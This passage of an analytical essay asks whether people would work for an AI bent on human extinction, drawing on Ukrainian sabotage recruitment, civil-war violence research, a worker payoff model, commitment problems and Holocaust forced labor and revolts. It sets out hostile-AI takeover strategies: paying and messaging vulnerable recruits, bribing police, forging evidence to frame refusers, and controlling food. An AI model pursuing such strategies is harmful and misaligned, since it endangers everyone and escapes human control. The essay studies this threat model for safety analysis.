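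ACLED's data also allow a crude check on how much the threat to the nation matters. Ukraine recruits Russians for sabotage in much the same way, and seems to have done it first. Ukraine isn't trying to wipe out the Russian nation, so if such a threat were a powerful deterrent, Russia should have had much more trouble finding recruits than Ukraine did. The data include roughly 720 incidents in Russia, about five per million inhabitants, including attacks by professional agents and by Russians who oppose the war. In Ukraine, local recruits alone carried out about nine per million. The countries also differ in many other ways, including poverty, how hard each side recruits and how freely the press can report. The comparison therefore can't rule out an effect, but it shows no sign of a large one.

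If a hostile AI could recruit worldwide at the Ukrainian rate, about 370,000 people would work for it. That is far more than the thousand workers in Cotra's scenario and far fewer than the tens of millions Lee thought would be needed. This total covers nearly three years of mostly one-off errands, so far fewer people would be working on any given day.

In one respect, Russia can recruit Ukrainians more easily than an AI hostile to humanity could recruit people, because a Ukrainian can change sides. Police accuse a 14-year-old girl from Rivne of killing a soldier in January 2026 on the instructions of a Russian she had met on Telegram, who had promised to get her into occupied territory. Whether or not the promise was sincere, there was somewhere for her to go, and there were people there whom Russia was not trying to kill. People recruited by an AI hostile to all humans could not escape its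 hostility by changing sides, because they would still be human.

### Staff who fear what they are building

Some people already work on AI while believing that it could kill everyone. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many of their researchers, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they kept building AI afterward. Some employees resigned over the danger in 2026, but many others who took it seriously stayed.

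People who stay in jobs building AI that might wipe out humanity usually say they are lowering the risk, so their staying does not necessarily show that loyalty to humanity is too weak for the optimist to rely on. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that research on making AI safe needs access to the most capable models. On this view, if careful people left, less careful people would build the same systems.

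Good salaries make this convenient to believe, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the salaries influence the belief. But even if the belief is wrong, these employees are not knowingly serving an enemy. Their employers say they want to prevent extinction, and the staff regard it as a possible accident. Many would say they stay out of concern for humanity. Their conduct therefore tells us very little about what they would do if they knew the AI was hostile.

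Their reasoning could still hold after the news, though. Suppose a power station supplies both a hostile AI's data center and a city hospital. An engineer there might stay on to keep the hospital running, to be able to cut the power at the right moment, or to keep someone worse from taking over the controls. A person loyal to humanity could go to work for any of these reasons, and the AI would meanwhile get its electricity. Loyalty would produce a walkout only if loyal people agreed that walking out was the right way to help. A clear order from a government they trusted might settle the matter, but without one, many of them could reasonably disagree.

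### Whether people feel loyal to the species

Humanity has no equivalent of Ukraine's flag, army or law against treason, and until now it has had no outsiders to unite against. Loyalty to the species might be much weaker than loyalty to a nation, in which case the Ukrainian numbers would underestimate how many people would work for an AI.

Psychologists have tried to measure this attachment. *All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (McFarland, Webb and Brown, 2012) presents a questionnaire that asks Americans the same nine questions about people in their community, Americans, and people all over the world. It asks, for example, how close they feel to each group and how much they want to help its members in need. Asking about all three groups lets researchers separate an attachment to humanity from a general tendency to feel warmly about people.

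People's answers are somewhat related to what they do. Members of the campaign group Human Rights Watch scored higher than the general public. High scorers also valued American and foreign lives more equally, knew more about humanitarian problems abroad and were more willing to give to international relief. *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (Buchan et al., 2011) found a similar link in an experiment with real money. People in six countries divided tokens between themselves, a local group and a group that included strangers from other countries. Those who identified more with the world as a whole gave more to the international group, even after the researchers controlled for how much participants expected others to give.

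This is evidence that attachment to humanity exists and varies a lot from person to person. It is weaker evidence about whether people would refuse to work for humanity's enemy. Giving some tokens to strangers is a small sacrifice, while giving up a wage in the middle of a crisis could mean a family loses its home. The studies are also about helping people far away, and someone with no interest in famine relief might still be horrified at the thought of human extinction, if only because it would include their own children.

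An openly hostile AI might also strengthen people's attachment to humanity. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) found that reminding people of the spread of robot workers made them less prejudiced against other races and religions. In one experiment, people given this reminder also divided pay more equally between their own group and others. The paper traced the effect to a stronger sense that all humans belong together. Those robots were only competitors for jobs. Machines trying to kill everyone might have a much larger effect, though they might also set off panic and fights over who gets protected.

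A rise in the average would help the optimist most if the AI needed a large share of some workforce, such as most of the technicians in the world's chip factories. It would do much less to stop an AI that needed only a few thousand people. Like Russia's handlers, such an AI could keep messaging people who were in debt, addicted or isolated until enough of them agreed.

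## When refusing to work brings no safety

Fear might keep people from working for a hostile AI even if loyalty did not. Someone who obeys a cartel can usually expect the cartel to leave them alone, but an AI that meant to kill everyone would eventually kill its workers too. Optimists infer that nobody would have a reason to serve it.

If an AI hostile to humanity would kill people whether or not they worked for it, neither working nor refusing would protect them. An engineer who quit would lose their salary and still die if the AI won.

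### Threats that leave a way out

People obey a threat only if they expect obeying to make them safer. If a robber clearly intends to shoot the clerk either way, the clerk has no reason to open the till.

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), builds much of a theory of civil war on this point. Selective violence punishes people for what they individually did, so anyone who avoids those acts can expect to stay safe. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, also by Kalyvas, defines indiscriminate violence as violence against people chosen because they belong to some group, whatever they did. Selective killing can still happen on a huge scale. By one estimate, the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in about fifteen years.

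Civilians often respond to selective threats by obeying. During the Spanish Civil War, troops from both sides camped in the hills above the village of Valdemora and demanded food. The mayor took an equal amount from every family and sent it up. Troops killed several people in the area who refused such demands in 1936, and the villagers thought those people had wasted their lives.

Obedience offers much less protection when violence is indiscriminate. In occupied Poland, German terror continued and even grew whether or not people met the occupiers' demands, so many Poles stopped expecting obedience to protect them. A German report described Soviet citizens who similarly reasoned that the Germans would shoot them sooner or later if they stayed, while the partisans at least offered a chance. German observers in Yugoslavia concluded that reprisals were driving peaceful Serbs to join the resistance.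 Kalyvas draws on many such cases to propose that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil wars. He calls this a conjecture because nobody has good data on how many people would have joined the rebels without the violence.

An AI that planned to exterminate humanity would threaten everyone for being human. If people responded as the Serbs did, they would side with the governments fighting it, and the optimist would be right.

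### When nobody can offer protection

The Serbs had partisans to join. Kalyvas argues that civilians tend to support whichever side best protects them, so indiscriminate violence backfires only when a rival can shelter the victims. Otherwise, people give in to the side that is killing them.

In October 1941, after a small new partisan group killed some German soldiers in northern Greece, German troops burned the villages of Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia and shot all 207 men living there. Men from nearby villages then formed militias to keep the partisans out, and in a few cases caught partisans and handed them to the Germans. By 1943 the Greek resistance was strong enough to protect civilians, and German reprisals no longer turned villagers against the partisans.

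So the optimist's argument depends on governments being able to protect people who refuse to work for the AI. Governments probably could early in a conflict, because they would still have police, armies and most of the territory. But if the AI had already seized military power, as in the scenario Cotra raised, people who refused would be more like the villagers around Kerdilia.

The most careful evidence that indiscriminate violence can subdue people comes from Chechnya. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on Chechen towns and villages between 2000 and 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and fell more or less at random. About 71% came from a base whose gunners fired at irregular times simply to make movement dangerous. The rest came from a base where drunkenness and accidents seem to have been the main causes.

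The Russian guns had 147 settlements within range and hit 73 of them at least once. Lyall matched each strike with an unshelled settlement that was similar to the target in population, poverty, terrain, recent rebel attacks and several other respects. He then counted rebel attacks in both places during the 90 days before and after the strike.

The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled settlements, but only from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Lyall attributes the difference between the two declines, 0.51 attacks per strike or about 24%, to the shelling. Attacks did not rise in neighboring villages, so the rebels apparently had not just moved there.

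This result counts against the idea that people always fight back when obedience cannot save them. Lyall suggests that villagers may have blamed the rebels for the shelling and pressed them to stop fighting, though he cannot confirm this from the data. The study covers only three months after each strike, and it cannot show whether a gentler policy would have worked better.

Lyall's study has a bigger limitation when applied to an AI that needs labor. It is evidence that indiscriminate violence can make people passive, but not that it can make them work. An occupying army gets most of what it wants when a frightened village stops shooting at its soldiers, whereas an AI would need people to turn up every morning and repair transformers.

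The amount of violence also seems to matter. Zhukov (2023) studied 35,130 incidents of government violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, found a threshold in the effect of repression, and checked for it in other conflicts. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II*, governments do worst with a moderate amount of violence, which turns people against them while leaving the rebels able to fight back. The wider literature remains divided. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* lists studies on both sides and finds no theory that explains how the benefits to the perpetrator could outweigh the resentment that violence causes.

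None of this research covers extermination, which Kalyvas explicitly excludes from his theory. He assumes that at least one side wants to control the population. Even the Germans at Kerdilia offered a kind of bargain, in which villages that kept the partisans out could hope to escape the same treatment.

Even an AI that planned to kill everyone eventually would also want to control people while it still depended on human workers. It could kill those who refused to work and leave the others alone until it no longer needed them, so the workers would at least gain time.

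### A worker's choice in numbers

Suppose the AI does not punish people who refuse to work for it. A self-interested person then faces a choice like the one the economist Gordon Tullock (1971) described for rebels in *The paradox of revolution*. A successful revolution benefits everyone, including people who took no part, and one more rebel hardly changes the odds of success. So a self-interested person should ignore the public benefit and weigh only the private rewards and dangers of taking part. Usually that means staying home and letting others fight, which economists call free riding.

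Refusing to work for a hostile AI has the same structure. Everyone would benefit if the AI ran out of workers, including people who had kept taking its money.

This invented model illustrates the reasoning for a single worker who cares only about their own life and income. Let *P* be the chance that the AI wins if the worker refuses, and *m* the amount by which working raises that chance. If the AI loses, the worker survives either way. If it wins, it spares a worker with probability *s<sub>W</sub>* and someone who refused with probability *s<sub>R</sub>*. A refuser's chance of dying is therefore *P*(1 − *s<sub>R</sub>*), and a worker's is (*P* + *m*)(1 − *s<sub>W</sub>*).

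The worker values their own life at *V* dollars. The wage is *b*, or the extra pay if the worker could get another job. The AI imposes a penalty *c* on people who refuse, and other people impose a penalty *d* on those who work for it. The gain from working instead of refusing is

$$b + c - d + V\left[P(s_W - s_R) - m(1 - s_W)\right]$$

The term *P*(*s<sub>W</sub>* − *s<sub>R</sub>*) is the protection premium, the extra chance of survival that a person gains by working. The term *m*(1 − *s<sub>W</sub>*) is the extra danger that workers bring on themselves by helping the AI win.

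Suppose the wage is $20,000, the AI imposes no penalty, a life is valued at $10 million, and the AI has a 30% chance of winning. In every row below, the AI spares nobody who refused.

| Chance that the AI spares a worker | Penalty from other people | Worker's effect on the AI's chance of winning | Gain from working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | one in a million | $19,990 |
| 0 | $50,000 | one in a million | −$30,010 |
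| 10% | $50,000 | one in a million | $269,991 |
| 0 | $0 | one in a hundred | −$80,000 |

The top row is a problem for the optimist. This worker is certain that the AI will kill everyone if it wins, and still comes out ahead by taking the job. The 30% risk of death doesn't affect the decision because it is the same either way. Only the tiny extra risk that the worker creates counts against the job, and it costs them $10.

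But other people can also easily deter a worker whom the AI will not spare, since any penalty above $19,990 is enough. If working brought a 10% chance of survival, the penalty would have to be about $320,000. So a threat to everyone does not make people refuse to work, but it removes the AI's strongest inducement and makes ordinary punishments much more effective. A cartel that reliably spares people who obey keeps that inducement.

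Even with the $50,000 penalty in place, the AI could make working worthwhile again by offering roughly a 1% chance of being spared. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether workers would believe a promise to spare them. Merely delaying their deaths could also be enough. Suppose that after winning, the AI would kill refusers at once but keep workers alive for two more years, and that a worker values each year at $250,000. At a 30% chance of the AI winning, that delay is worth $150,000, five times the loss in the second row.

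The bottom row shows what happens when a worker is hard to replace. Someone whose work raised the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point would lose $80,000 by taking the job, even if nobody punished them. At a wage of $20,000, self-interest alone deters a person only if their work raises that chance by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A few people with rare skills might have that much influence, but hardly any power station operators or miners would.

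#### What the model leaves out

Money may be worth less to someone who expects the world to end. A person with a 30% chance of dying soon has less reason to save for retirement and more reason to spend time with their family. They still have to buy groceries, though, and a crisis might make a steady wage more valuable.

The model also treats each worker's choice as separate from the others. But in the earlier example of a power station that needs sixty of its hundred operators, the forty-first to quit shuts it down. As more operators leave, each remaining one matters more.

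In *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, Apolte (2016) reproduces Tullock's main results but argues that Tullock overlooked revolutions that people bring about unintentionally, through individual acts that require little sacrifice. A walkout might begin this way. In the first week of such a crisis, many people would stay home with their children without thinking of it as resistance, and some plants would stop. Apolte still accepts Tullock's conclusion that one cannot predict an uprising from how badly off people are. If this also holds for a hostile AI, one could not predict how many people would refuse to work for it from how horrific its intentions were.

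Tullock's argument also assumes that staying out of a rebellion is fairly safe. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, dispute this with figures from the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where communist-led rebels fought German troops and local militias in 1943 and 1944. The two sides killed 4.82% of civilian men of military age in one year. On these numbers, joining either side was slightly safer than remaining a civilian, since 4.00% of the local rebels and 4.67% of the local militiamen died in action over the same period.

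The comparison is based on only 20 dead rebels and 14 dead militiamen, and it leaves out 15 local rebels who died soon afterward in the battle for Athens, so the claim that fighting was safer is shaky. The weaker claim, that staying out was also very dangerous, looks sound, and it explains why people might join an armed group for protection.

An AI that would spare nobody could not recruit people by offering them safety once they understood its plans. Governments could, but only against dangers they could do something about. Kalyvas and Kocher exclude conventional wars from their argument partly because civilians cannot escape aerial bombing by switching sides. Switching sides would not protect anyone either if an AI attacked with an engineered disease that governments could not stop. People's choices would then depend on things other than safety, such as wages, punishments and what they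 felt they owed to others.

### Counting other people's lives

The worker in the model cares about nobody else. Suppose the worker instead values the life of each of the world's eight billion people at $3. Working for the AI raises everyone's risk of death by one in a million, so the expected harm to others is $24,000. This turns the worker's gain of $19,990 into a loss of about $4,000. The break-even value is around $2.50 per life, and almost anyone would say a stranger's life is worth at least that much.

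The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should not ignore a very small chance of affecting an outcome when that outcome affects a very large number of people. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan later used similar arithmetic to explain why voting can be rational. In a bigger country, one vote is less likely to decide the election, but the result affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

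The number of people at risk and each worker's effect don't cancel out for the AI's workers, because the number at risk stays at eight billion however many workers the AI has, while each worker's effect shrinks as the workforce grows. If one worker's effect were one in a hundred million, the worker would have to value each stranger's life at about $250 before the harm outweighed the wage. Concern for others would therefore deter people most when the AI needed few workers and could not easily replace them.

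It is unclear whether anyone reasons like this. Gelman (2005) points out in *Why vote?* that people's views on the national economy predict their votes better than their own finances do, which fits the idea that they vote partly for other people's benefit. But voting takes an hour or so, and someone who votes generously might not give up $20,000. People might also vote on the national economy because they doubt that the government had much to do with their own finances.

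Evidence from wars is less encouraging. One Afghan fighter said, "I joined the Taliban because they were stronger." By then he had switched to the Northern Alliance, which had become the stronger side. During the Vietnam War, the South Vietnamese government forced many peasants into refugee camps. This turned a lot of them into Vietcong sympathizers, but according to the research that Kalyvas reviews, most still cooperated with the government while they were in its camps.

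However, the peasants could stay alive by cooperating, and the Afghan fighter by changing sides. An AI that spared nobody could offer only money. The wars show that people often set aside their concern for a cause to save their own lives, but not that they would do so for a wage. In this respect the lack of a safe side helps the optimist's case, because a worker with qualms has less reason to suppress them.

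The Ukrainians who burned army vehicles for a few hundred dollars show that a small payment is enough for some people. This is consistent with the model, because people differ in how much they value strangers.

Anger could also matter, and weighing risks against rewards doesn't account for it. Kalyvas quotes a 13-year-old in Darfur who joined the rebels because government forces or their allies had killed his father. A worker whose relatives the AI had killed might refuse to work for it at any wage. But Kalyvas also finds that anger leads to armed resistance only where an organization makes it possible, and that people otherwise mostly stay passive. Quitting a job takes less organization than fighting, so anger might be more effective against an employer than against an army.

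Real recruits seem to have several motives at once. Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein surveyed former fighters and civilians in Sierra Leone after its civil war. The Monkey Cage's *Why Do People Fight in Civil Wars?* (2008) reports that social and economic position, what each person stood to gain or lose by joining, and pressure from friends and neighbors all help explain who took part. Such pressure is a penalty or reward that other people impose, so it belongs in *d* as much as a prison sentence does.

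### Whether other people would punish the AI's helpers

Even if a universal threat makes workers easy to deter, somebody still has to deter them, and the example of the cartels suggests that this is difficult. On the estimates given earlier, Mexico imprisoned about 5,700 of roughly 175,000 cartel members in 2021, or about one in thirty. If going to prison is as bad for a member as losing $500,000 (an illustrative figure), the expected penalty is only about $16,000 a year, less than the wage in the model. To raise the expected penalty to $50,000, the state would have to imprison one member in ten each year.

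Governments would have strong reasons to do better against an AI's helpers than against a cartel's. A cartel threatens some officials and pays others, but an AI trying to cause human extinction would threaten all officials and their children. Most states already punish helping an enemy in wartime more severely than ordinary crime, and Ukrainians who carry out sabotage for Russia can face life in prison. Some of the work would also be hard to hide. Smugglers can change routes, but a chip factory has a fixed location where police can wait for the people who work there.

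Private citizens might attack people who work for a hostile AI without waiting for the police. In the Argolid, rebels killed 372 civilians in a year, out of a rural population of about 45,000. Kalyvas and Kocher estimate that about two-thirds of these killings were aimed at particular people. During the 1971 war in Bangladesh, a local volunteer guided a Pakistani army column to a rebel hideout. He came home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped.

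An employer can protect its helpers from such revenge only if it stays nearby. According to German reports from occupied Ukraine, villagers who might have cooperated were exposed to partisan reprisals because the nearest garrison was too far away and patrols rarely came. An AI might be able to guard a power station with armed drones, but it would need something closer to control of the town to guard every operator's home.

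These cases all come from wars between groups of people, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that governments still in control of their territory would punish an AI's known helpers more harshly than Mexico punishes cartel members. The penalty would not need to be extreme, because it would only have to outweigh a wage, not a chance of survival.

Bribery could undermine this. A police officer deciding whether to take the AI's bribe faces almost the same calculation as the worker in the top row of the table, because the bribe is certain and the officer's effect on whether humanity survives is tiny. Free riding is as much a problem for punishment as for refusal. Governments partly solve it by paying the police and punishing corrupt officers, but that was apparently not enough around the Izaguirre ranch, and an AI might have far more money to spend than a cartel.

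A government might also want the AI's workers to keep working. If a power station supplied both the AI's data center and a hospital, arresting its operators would cut off the hospital's power. The government would probably prefer to disconnect the data center and keep the operators at work. If it couldn't disconnect one without the other, it might tolerate work that helped the AI. And if the AI had already gained influence over the government, the government might punish people for refusing to work.

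Governments would also have to punish the right people. In the model, *d* is the extra penalty a person suffers for working, so *d* shrinks if the authorities often punish those who refused. Such mistakes can be very common. In the Phoenix Program, the United States and South Vietnam tried to identify and then capture or kill members of the Vietcong's underground organization. Kalyvas and Kocher analyzed records of about 59,000 suspects from the early 1970s. Government forces had killed or captured more than half of the suspects whom the program had not confirmed as Vietcong, but only about 6% of those it had confirmed.

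Kalyvas and Kocher estimate that the program killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent, assuming that confirmation made no difference to how easy either group was to catch. The exact ratio depends heavily on that assumption, but a plausible reason for such a gap is that real agents knew they were in danger and hid. During the German occupation of Greece, some village men with no ties to the partisans slept at home because they thought they had nothing to fear. The Germans caught them, while the partisans' helpers were sleeping outside the village.

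Informers also lied. One man who informed on the Vietcong denounced people his family owed money to, and wiped out three generations of debt. An AI could frame people on a much larger scale by forging messages and payments that made engineers who had refused to work for it look like its employees.

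## Sharing the spoils, and whether an AI's promises to its workers could be believed

A cartel gives its members a cut of what it takes, while an AI that meant to kill everyone would leave nobody to enjoy a cut. Optimists can use this to explain why people join cartels but would not join the AI. This explanation works only if ordinary criminal workers share the spoils, and judging by one gang's account books, most of them get very little.

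### What a drug gang paid its members

*An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (Levitt and Venkatesh, 2000) uses four years of records kept by the leader of a crack-selling gang in a large American city. The records list the gang's monthly income from drugs and extortion and its monthly spending on supplies, weapons, wages and payments to the larger gang above it.

Average pay rose from about $6 an hour to about $11 over the four years, somewhat more than members could have earned legally. But the leader made between $50,000 and $130,000 a year, while the foot soldiers, the young men who sold on the street, earned less than the minimum wage for most of the period. About 7% of members died violently each year. At that rate, a quarter of them would be dead within four years. The risk was roughly twice what Caulkins and colleagues calculated for Mexican cartels.

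Levitt and Venkatesh conclude that the danger more than cancelled out the small advantage in pay, and that the main economic attraction was the prospect of getting rich later. Like an actor waiting tables, a foot soldier accepted bad pay for a small chance at a very good job. Levitt and Venkatesh also doubt that money alone could explain why people joined.

This evidence comes from one gang that sold drugs on American street corners decades ago, and a Mexican gunman's pay may be quite different. But if the pattern is common, the spoils that keep members working for a criminal employer are mostly ones they have not yet received.

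An AI could pay wages too, probably better ones, but it would have more trouble offering a career. Suppose a foot soldier gives up $5,000 a year for four years in return for a one-in-ten chance of a leader's job worth an extra $300,000. Ignoring the danger, he pays $20,000 for a chance worth $30,000. If he comes to believe there is a 50% risk that everyone will be dead before he can take the job, his chance of promotion is worth only $15,000, and he should leave.

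Gangs pay people cheaply by promising later rewards that most never collect. A hostile AI could not copy this and would have to pay cash immediately. That is a handicap, but perhaps not a large one for a rich employer. Workers who fear they will never collect later rewards would also find honest careers less attractive, since promotions and pensions come late too.

The AI could overcome this handicap if its workers believed that they, at least, would have a future. It could then promise them far more than a gang leader earns, because an AI that won would control everything.

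### Why a sincere offer might not be enough

A commitment problem arises when people cannot believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) used the idea to explain why two countries might fight even though both would be better off with a deal.

In one of his examples, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. People can often solve this sort of problem by dealing with each other repeatedly and punishing anyone who cheats, but a gunslinger who gets cheated is dead and can't punish the other.

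Closer to the AI's situation is Fearon's model of a rising power. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period. If they fight, the rising state wins with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> now and with a higher probability, *p*<sub>2</sub>, from the next period on. Fighting costs the declining state *c*, and both states value a benefit one period away at a fraction *δ* of the same benefit today. The declining state does better by attacking immediately if

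$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2$$

Suppose *δ* is 0.9, the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump from 30% to 90%, and the declining state would lose a whole period's worth of the prize by fighting. The left side is then 0.51 and the right side 0.01, so the declining state should attack. Even an offer from the rising state to hand over everything in the first period wouldn't be enough, because nothing stops the rising state from using its new strength afterward.

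In this model, both sides understand each other's motives perfectly. The distrust comes from what the stronger side will be able to gain later. To reassure its workers, an AI would therefore have to convince them that it would still want them alive once they were no longer useful to it, not just that it had nothing against them personally.

Some jobs would make an AI's promises even harder to believe. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, and Fearon explains that the Finns feared Stalin would use the advantage the islands gave him to demand more. A technician who helps an AI build repair robots is in a similar position, since each working robot makes the AI less dependent on the technician.

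#### Reasoning back from the last year

A cartel has no courts to enforce its promises either. But it will keep needing drivers, and it would have trouble hiring them if it routinely murdered those who had done their jobs. That continuing need gives its current workers some protection, whereas the AI will stop needing people once it is self-sufficient.

Suppose an AI needs a technician for exactly three more years, after which robots can do the work. At the start of each year, the technician chooses whether to work. At the end of each year, the AI chooses whether to keep its promise not to kill the technician. Keeping the promise is a slight disadvantage to the AI. The technician prefers working to quitting if the AI will keep its promise, but prefers quitting to working and being killed.

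Suppose an AI needs a technician for exactly three years and promises to reward each year's work when the year ends. At the end of year three, the AI has no more use for the technician, so it breaks its promise. The technician foresees this and quits before year three begins. The AI therefore knows at the end of year two that it will get no more work whatever it does, so it breaks its promise then. The technician foresees that too and won't work in year two or, by the same reasoning, in year one. In this final-period problem, cooperation that would have suited both sides for years never starts because both know when it must end, whether that is after three years or thirty.

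The example depends on the technician being able to quit safely. If the AI kills anyone who quits, refusing to work in year three only means dying a year sooner, so the technician works. The AI wants that third year of labor, so it keeps the technician alive through the first two and gets all three years of work.

A captive might still rebel, and would have more reason to as the end approached. Suppose a captive will die in two years but could expect to live forty more after a successful escape. Trying to escape then gains them years on average if the chance of success is above 5%. With a month left, a chance of about 0.2% is enough. If people reason roughly like this, free workers would probably leave early, while captives would work for a long time and revolt near the end.

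### The Łódź ghetto

During the Second World War, Nazi Germany forced some Jewish prisoners to work while it was murdering the rest, and it meant to murder the workers as well. Guards killed people who refused. Many of the prisoners had already lost their whole families. They did not consent to this work, and we can learn little from it about what free people would do for a wage. It can help answer the smaller question of whether people who worked for their intended killers acted differently once the work was running out.

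By the end of 1942, about 204,800 people had passed through the ghetto in the Polish city of Łódź, according to Echoes and Reflections' *The Lodz Ghetto* (2017). Mordechai Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Germans had appointed to head the ghetto, thought factories were the only way to keep its people alive, because Jewish workers might survive until liberation if the Germans found them valuable. The policy became known as "salvation through labor".

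For a while it seemed to work. When deportations to the death camps began in early 1942, having a job protected people at least temporarily, according to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. The German army and German companies made large profits from the workshops. Taube Center's *End of the Łódź Ghetto* says these profits are why the ghetto lasted longer than any other in occupied Poland.

In the spring of 1944 the Germans decided to destroy the Łódź ghetto anyway. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Lodz Ghetto*, that August they deported some 75,000 people, including Rumkowski, to their deaths at Auschwitz-Birkenau. The last transport left on August 29, less than five months before Soviet troops reached the city. Between 7,000 and 10,000 Jews from Łódź survived the Holocaust.

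Wirtualne Muzeum Dziedzictwo Żydów Łódzkich, an online museum of the city's Jewish heritage, explains that people still disagree about Rumkowski. Critics accuse him of collaborating, while his defenders argue that the work he organized kept the ghetto going until that summer. The Soviet army came near enough that the hope of outlasting the Germans was not absurd. An AI's workers could similarly hope that if they stayed useful for long enough, someone else would defeat it, but their work would make its defeat less likely.

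The Germans still had plenty of use for the Łódź ghetto's labor when they destroyed it, so Łódź is not a clean example of the final-period problem. They gave up a profitable workforce because they wanted its members dead. Being useful protects workers only if their employer cares more about the work than about killing them. An AI that killed people only because they were in its way would probably be more predictable in this respect than one that hated them.

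By August 1944, many people in the Lodz ghetto no longer believed what the Germans told them. Yad Vashem's *Transport from Lodz, Ghetto, Poland to Auschwitz Birkenau, Extermination Camp, Poland* describes how people at an assembly site distrusted Hans Biebow, who ran the German ghetto administration, when he and the head of the local Gestapo promised that the deportees would be safe in Germany and were needed there to clear the ruins of bombed cities.

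Many people disbelieved the Germans and hid or refused to report, so the Germans stopped the food rations and dragged people out of their homes. Menachem Friedrich, a survivor, testified that his family tried to hide but went to the assembly area because they were afraid of starving. An AI that controlled a town's food could likewise do without its workers' trust.

### The revolts in the killing centers

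The SS kept small groups of mostly Jewish prisoners alive at Treblinka, Sobibor and Auschwitz-Birkenau to sort the belongings of the dead and dispose of the bodies, and prisoners revolted at all three camps.

#### Treblinka

The SS kept 600 to 1,000 prisoners at Treblinka as workers, the historian Jacob Flaws writes in the National WWII Museum's *The Treblinka Uprising*. The SS murdered and replaced most of them every few weeks, but let some skilled craftsmen live longer. A group that probably included several of these craftsmen began plotting in late 1942 or early 1943, after concluding that they would leave Treblinka only by dying, escaping or fighting.

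By late spring, fewer transports were arriving. Yankiel Wiernik, a carpenter who could move around the camp fairly freely, noticed that the work of burying and burning bodies was about three-quarters done. Fearing that the SS would soon kill all the workers, the plotters chose June 15 for a revolt. They had to postpone it more than once and finally rose up on August 2. About 300 escaped. Estimates of how many survived the war range from 50 to about 100.

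Besides the dwindling work, the Warsaw ghetto uprising that April had encouraged them, and German History in Documents and Images also mentions the German defeat at Stalingrad. They had begun plotting months before the transports slowed, so the approaching end seems to have prompted them to set a date rather than given them the idea.

#### Sobibor

In the spring of 1943, fewer transports arrived at Sobibor, and rumors started that the camp would close. The prisoners soon had good evidence that they would be killed if it did. After dismantling Belzec, another killing center, the SS brought its last workers to Sobibor and shot them on the railway platform. Prisoners sorting the victims' clothes found notes. One was by someone who had worked at Belzec for a year, and it explained that the SS had promised to take the workers to Germany and had given them three days' bread, canned food and vodka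 for the journey. Sobiborinterviews.nl's *Preparation* reproduces the note, which includes the warning, "Understand that after us, death also awaits you!"

The notes made the prisoners' escape plans more urgent, but none of the prisoners could organize an escape. In September a transport from Minsk brought Jewish soldiers from the Soviet army, and one of them, Alexander Pechersky, worked out a plan within three weeks. On October 14 the prisoners killed eleven guards and about 300 escaped, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Killing Center Revolts*. Of those who escaped, fifty were alive at the end of the war.

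The rumor of closure may have been wrong. That summer the Germans had decided to enlarge Sobibor so that prisoners could salvage captured ammunition there, and the construction had partly calmed the prisoners' fears. They knew they would eventually be killed but not when, and that was apparently enough to make them revolt.

#### Auschwitz-Birkenau

The Sonderkommando was a squad of prisoners forced to work in the gas chambers and crematoria at Auschwitz. Adolf Eichmann had ordered the SS to kill them after each large extermination campaign. But the SS found that experienced prisoners worked more efficiently, and it killed the whole squad only once, in December 1942. These details come from *Sonderkommando*, an exhibit by the camp's museum on Google Arts & Culture. The exhibit describes the prisoners as "absolutely aware" of what awaited them.

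*The Revolt of Sonderkommando Prisoners*, from the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum, presents historian Igor Bartosik's account of the prisoners' resistance. The squad of 1942 planned a revolt, probably because they had nearly finished digging up mass graves and expected the SS to kill them afterward, but the SS acted first. Bartosik dates the origins of the later revolt to between February and April 1944. By then far fewer transports were arriving, and the SS had sent more than two hundred Sonderkommando prisoners to another camp and shot them.

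The killing then accelerated again with the deportation of the Jews of Hungary, and the squad grew to about 870. When the transports declined in late summer, the SS began reducing the squad. It told 200 men it was transferring them to another camp and then shot them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Sonderkommando Uprising in Auschwitz-Birkenau*. On October 7, when the SS came for more, the prisoners attacked the guards and set fire to a crematorium. About 450 prisoners and three SS men died.

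According to Birkbeck's *The Special Squad uprising*, the squad had postponed the revolt repeatedly, partly because prisoners elsewhere in the camp would not join what looked to them like suicide. Bartosik knows of no earlier attack by squad members on an SS man at the crematoria. He thinks they saw no point, since killing a guard inside the fences would hardly have changed their situation.

### Two ways to read the revolts

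In all three camps, signs that the work was ending helped prompt the prisoners to organize and act against their killers, even though they were starving, terrorized and had almost no chance of success. The reasoning about captives predicts this, which gives the optimist some support. Some members of the Sonderkommando resisted well before the end was in sight by slowing their work and destroying valuables, although the SS murdered people it caught working slowly.

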